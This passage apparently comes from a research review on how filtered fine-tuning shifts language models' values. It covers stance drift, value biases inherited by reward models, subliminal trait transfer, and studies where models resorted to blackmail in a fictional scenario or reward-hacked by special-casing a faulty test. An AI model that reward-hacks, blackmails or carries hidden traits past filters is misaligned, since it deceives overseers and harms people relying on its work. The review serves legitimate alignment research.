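CalibSFT alone was about as well calibrated as RLCR but did not improve accuracy. On the non-mathematical tasks, it was also worse than the starting model at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The two methods worked best together, probably because RL can reinforce only the confidence levels a model already outputs. Three models that Wang and colleagues tested before training gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers.

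A developer could adapt this to filtered fine-tuning by using the rejected answers only to set the confidence that the model is trained to state. That works if a verifier can measure the success rate. For most alignment data, the developer would have to use the share of answers that a judge approves instead, and the model would learn to predict the judge's approval, which reflects the judge's biases.

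## Does filtering shift a model's values?

Value drift is a change during training in the stances a model takes on contested questions or the conduct it favours. Filtering could cause it in three ways. The filter may be more likely to pass answers that express particular values. The answers that pass may carry traits of the model that wrote them. And the trained model may learn something from the approved answers that the developer didn't mean to teach, such as a habit of reasoning.

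Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's values, and the change often depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. Researchers have hardly measured how much filtering adds to this change.

### How stances change during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. It answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality, and the average over a topic's questions gave the model's stance on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

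They first fine-tuned the models on one of two popular data sets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3B's average probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

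The models moved towards the stances in their data. Of the WildChat examples on these topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither data set's developers had set out to teach opinions. The WildChat shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training, though that was still about 69,000 examples.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two preference data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They conclude that this training had little effect on the models' stances, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar stances and differed in style.

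They tested that explanation by having a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelling the supportive answers as preferred. The table shows the change in Llama 3B's average probability of supporting immigration, in percentage points.

| Method | UltraFeedback | Pairs with opposite stances |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

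The wider gap in values had a very large effect on DPO, but not on PPO or SimPO, so it can't be the whole explanation. This comparison is rough because the two data sets differ in other ways and the starting models may have differed too. The changes on UltraFeedback also weren't always small. SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca did on immigration.

When the researchers labelled the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. PPO also learns only from answers the model writes, so it would seldom reward a stance that the model rarely takes.

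Filtered fine-tuning is supervised, so it should also move a model towards the stances in its data. But the answers in WildChat and Alpaca came from other models. When a model writes its own candidates, they reflect its own mix of stances, and only the filter or chance can change that mix. Suppose 30% of the candidates take a particular stance. To raise that share to 68%, a shift as large as WildChat's, a threshold filter would have to accept answers with that stance about five times as often as other answers. Best-of-4 could produce a shift that large with only a tiny bias. If the answers were otherwise equal and those with this stance always scored slightly higher, their share would rise to 76%.

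Views can also become less varied while the average stance stays the same. This can happen when best-of-n removes minority views from the data, and it happened when Olmo 3's answers to contested questions became more alike.

### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the reward model keeps some of the original model's values. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each scored single words as answers to 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

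The researchers compared words about agency (individual goals and abilities) with words about communion (relationships). The Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both kinds of model still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model and 5 and 0 for a Gemma-based model.

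The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words before they became reward models. Training on preferences reduced this difference. When Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With another data set, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. Even then, reward models built on Qwen differed from both others.

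Best-of-n depends on rankings of this kind. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad, a filter built on Llama might favour answers about opportunity, and one built on Gemma might favour answers about family. But this example extrapolates from single words, and Christian and colleagues did not train any models on the answers that their reward models scored highest. A developer could easily check a given data set for this problem by scoring the same candidates with reward models built on different base models and comparing the top-scoring answers.

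### Traits that survive the filter

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, and they called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model then trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction. After training, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

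According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student can inherit the teacher's trait as long as both models share a base model. The usual explanation is that the instruction or training that makes the teacher love cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same parameters can learn to match those numbers by shifting its parameters in a similar direction, and that shift also makes it love cats.

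Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model but is much stronger with one. They trained many students from Pythia, a family of small models, and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no favourite animal. When student and teacher shared a base model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models had different initial parameters and had seen their training data in different orders, only 19% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

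They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in the OLMo models. Much of the signal can therefore lie in which numbers are slightly more common across thousands of sequences, which a filter that grades one answer at a time cannot detect.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The effect also depended on the number of added parameters and vanished when the researchers trained the whole model, although Tang and colleagues did find it after training all of a much smaller model. Once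 a student acquires a trait, it may last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the trait weakened only slowly when each student became the next teacher.

In filtered fine-tuning, the generator and the trained model often share a base model. If they are the same model with the same instructions, the generator has no new trait to pass on. The risk arises when the generator has had extra training or instructions. For example, the generator for STAR-1 received a written safety policy with each request.

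A model that only selects data can also pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which the developer uses a model with a prompted trait only to select from existing preference data. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that this can transfer a preference even between model families. This supports the worry about inherited values in reward models, although the researchers gave the selecting model its trait on purpose.

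### Removing examples or replacing them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with more ordinary data. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Both behaviours appeared when a stronger Gemini model had written the answers, but did not persist with Olmo 3's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

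The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For the confusion about dates, they picked out 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role-play. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo 3's original ones removed the behaviour.

One likely reason is that when examples are dropped, the model generalizes from the remaining Gemini answers to the prompts that are missing. Replacing the answers gives it a different example to follow. If a developer's filter rejects bad conduct on some kind of prompt, this is a reason to find good answers to those prompts instead of leaving them out.

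Subliminal learning is probably not the main cause, because the two Gemini models had different initial parameters and the traits did not transfer uniformly. The student doubted the date less often than its teacher but blackmailed more often. Subliminal learning may still have contributed, since Tang and colleagues' results suggest that different starting points weaken it without ruling it out.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

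A filter that checks only the final answer can let unwanted reasoning through. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems and could see the tests for each one. One test per problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. When told to pass the tests at any cost, the model cheated this way 28% of the time.

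The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a judge and manual checks to remove any cheating that remained. This left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original, even though every program in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the prompts, the same kind of training reduced cheating.

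The chains of thought probably explain much of this. In half of them the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. Because the instruction was deleted, the model learned to think about passing tests even when it wasn't asked to. The loss of problems that invite cheating is a less likely cause, because even if the model cheated on a problem 80% of the time, ten samples would include at least one honest answer 89% of the time.

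Subliminal learning cannot be the only cause either, because the data also affected other OpenAI models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, but still more than after training on ordinary honest answers. A model that already reasons about cheating has less to learn from the reasoning in the data and more from the honest programs.

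This is one small experiment on one type of task, and the researchers did not try training on the programs without the reasoning. They also think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But developers do use special instructions to generate training data and then delete the instructions. Kutasov and colleagues did this at Anthropic with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, which helped. They also describe reversing the cheating experiment by adding an instruction to be ruthless to the training prompts while keeping the well-behaved answers. This reduced misconduct further. A filter that is given only the answers cannot account for these effects, because they depend on how an answer differs from what its prompt would normally produce.

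### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on filtered dilemmas similar to those in their test (see the first section). They also trained it on conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and asked for advice.

| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, filtered for good conduct (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
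| The same, with answers that reason openly about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, final answers not rewritten | 19% |
| Advice to users, final answers rewritten (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the gap between the second and third rows was not due to the amount of data.

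The advice data worked as well as a dataset of similar dilemmas 28 times its size, even though the model in the advice conversations was not in a dilemma itself. Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the answer to fit the constitution better. Filtering has no equivalent of this step, without which misconduct fell only from 22% to 19%.

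Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone. Their results fit that view but don't establish the cause, since rewriting an answer may also make it clearer, more careful or more consistent. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

Training on dilemmas close to the test also generalised poorly, lowering misconduct on the test but not on a separate set of automated audits. A developer who tested a model only on prompts like those in its filtered training data could therefore mistake better behaviour on familiar prompts for an improvement in the model's values.

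### What is known about RL

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of supervised training and RL on a model's behavior. The researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL. The two sets scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating at programming.

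RL may still have shaped these values indirectly. If a model that had already been through RL wrote some of the fine-tuning answers, supervised training would pass on what that model had learned. The experiment also did not vary the filtering method, and Google DeepMind cautions against applying the result to other model families.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used supervised training for most of their experiments because it was faster. They report that the same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards, but give no figures for that comparison. They also found that improvements from earlier training on good conduct and on documents about Claude's constitution persisted when they continued training with RL.

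RL might be less prone to the problem in the cheating experiment. In RL, the model normally writes its answers and learns from them under the same prompt, so no deleted instruction distorts what it learns. GRPO also learns from low-scoring answers, so it would make the reasoning behind failed attempts at cheating less likely. But when reasoning about cheating ends in an honest program, rewarding the program also reinforces the reasoning.

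None of these studies fine-tuned one model on data selected by a filter's scores, trained another by RL with the same filter's scores as the reward, and then compared the two models' values. Such a comparison would also need a third model, fine-tuned on randomly chosen answers from the same generator, to show whether a change in values came from the filter or from the model that wrote the answers.
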